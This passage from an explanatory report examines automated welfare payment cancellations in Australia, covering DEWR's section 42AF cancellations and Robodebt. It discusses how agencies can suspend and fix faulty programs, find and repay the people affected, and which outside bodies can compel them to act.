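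The agency should decide in advance when to suspend the program, because a manager who has to choose during a crisis may hope that the final legal advice will be more favorable. A cluster should start an investigation, and the agency should stop the harmful decisions once it confirms a fault or receives legal advice that the program is probably operating unlawfully. Pausing the section 42AF cancellations would have cost roughly $53,000 a month in payments. It would also have weakened the pressure on people to meet their obligations, but that seems a smaller harm than unlawfully taking four weeks' income from someone below the poverty line.

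An agency can suspend only part of a program. Halina's agency could send everyone who needs help on exactly four days to an official and let the program decide the other cases. If it stopped the program completely, new applicants would get nothing. Someone must also check that the suspension works. After DEWR decided to pause cancellations, another 45 people still had their payments cancelled automatically.

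With a fixed rule, the agency can find the people affected fairly easily by running the repaired program on its old files and listing those whose results change. This would find everyone with a recorded 4 and a level of $150, but not someone whose 4 a clerk had misread as a 1. Where the law gave an official discretion and the program skipped it, running the program again cannot show what the official would have decided, so the agency should resolve the doubt in the person's favour. It should then pay what it owes without waiting for a claim, as the government mostly did with the Robodebt refunds, and withdraw any penalty or debt that followed from the error.

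An agency should test its program again whenever the law or the code changes, and should base the test on the Act, not on the business rules. In 2022, DEWR would have needed only one fictional file. It could have entered the government's own example, a person who missed a morning appointment and came that afternoon, and checked whether the system paused for an official to decide. Because the 2023 repair was faulty, agencies should also test after fixing an error, and include files in which an official has already corrected something.

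### What outside bodies can compel

An agency may know about a fault and still do nothing. Several outside bodies could then intervene, but their powers differ.

| Body | What it can order | What it can do about the program | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Administrative Review Tribunal | A new decision for the applicant | Publish important rulings and report systemic problems | The agency need not reopen other people's cases |
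| Federal Court | That a decision is invalid, or that an official must perform a legal duty | Declare the method unlawful | Someone has to sue, and the agency can settle first |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Documents and answers | Investigate every affected case without a complaint | Can only recommend a remedy |
| Auditor-General | Documents and answers | Examine the whole system and report to parliament | Cannot stop the program or order repayment |

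The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced Carney's tribunal in October 2024. It must publish decisions that have significant implications for government administration, and its president is responsible for telling ministers about systemic problems. A ruling like Carney's would now be harder to overlook, but it would still bind the agency only in the applicant's case.

A court has the strongest power, because an agency that ignores its ruling on the law can expect to lose the next case too. Courts are also the hardest option for a benefit recipient to use. Masterton and Amato both had legal aid. A person who has lost four weeks' payments, about $1,440, will rarely start a Federal Court case to recover them. A class action helps by combining many small claims, but it usually comes years after the harm.

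The Ombudsman does not need a claimant to bring a case, and it examined all 985 cancellations together. But an ombudsman depends on honest information, and the royal commission found that officials misled the Ombudsman's office when it investigated Robodebt in 2017. Agencies can also accept a recommendation but take a long time to act on it, as DEWR has with the Digital Protections Framework. The Ombudsman can report an agency's inaction to the prime minister and parliament, while a court could in principle order the secretary to make the framework if someone with the right to sue asked.

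The Auditor-General could test a program before anyone complained, but chooses among audits of the whole federal government and may not reach a particular program for years. The monitoring body in recommendation 17.2 would fill that gap because it would deal only with automated decisions. If parliament creates this body, the body should be able to suspend penalties and debt claims briefly while the agency shows that they are lawful, and the agency should be able to challenge the suspension in court. Agencies should also have to tell the body promptly about any serious legal doubt. Under such a duty, an outside body would have known about the section 42AF cancellations in September 2023, more than a year before DEWR briefed the Ombudsman.
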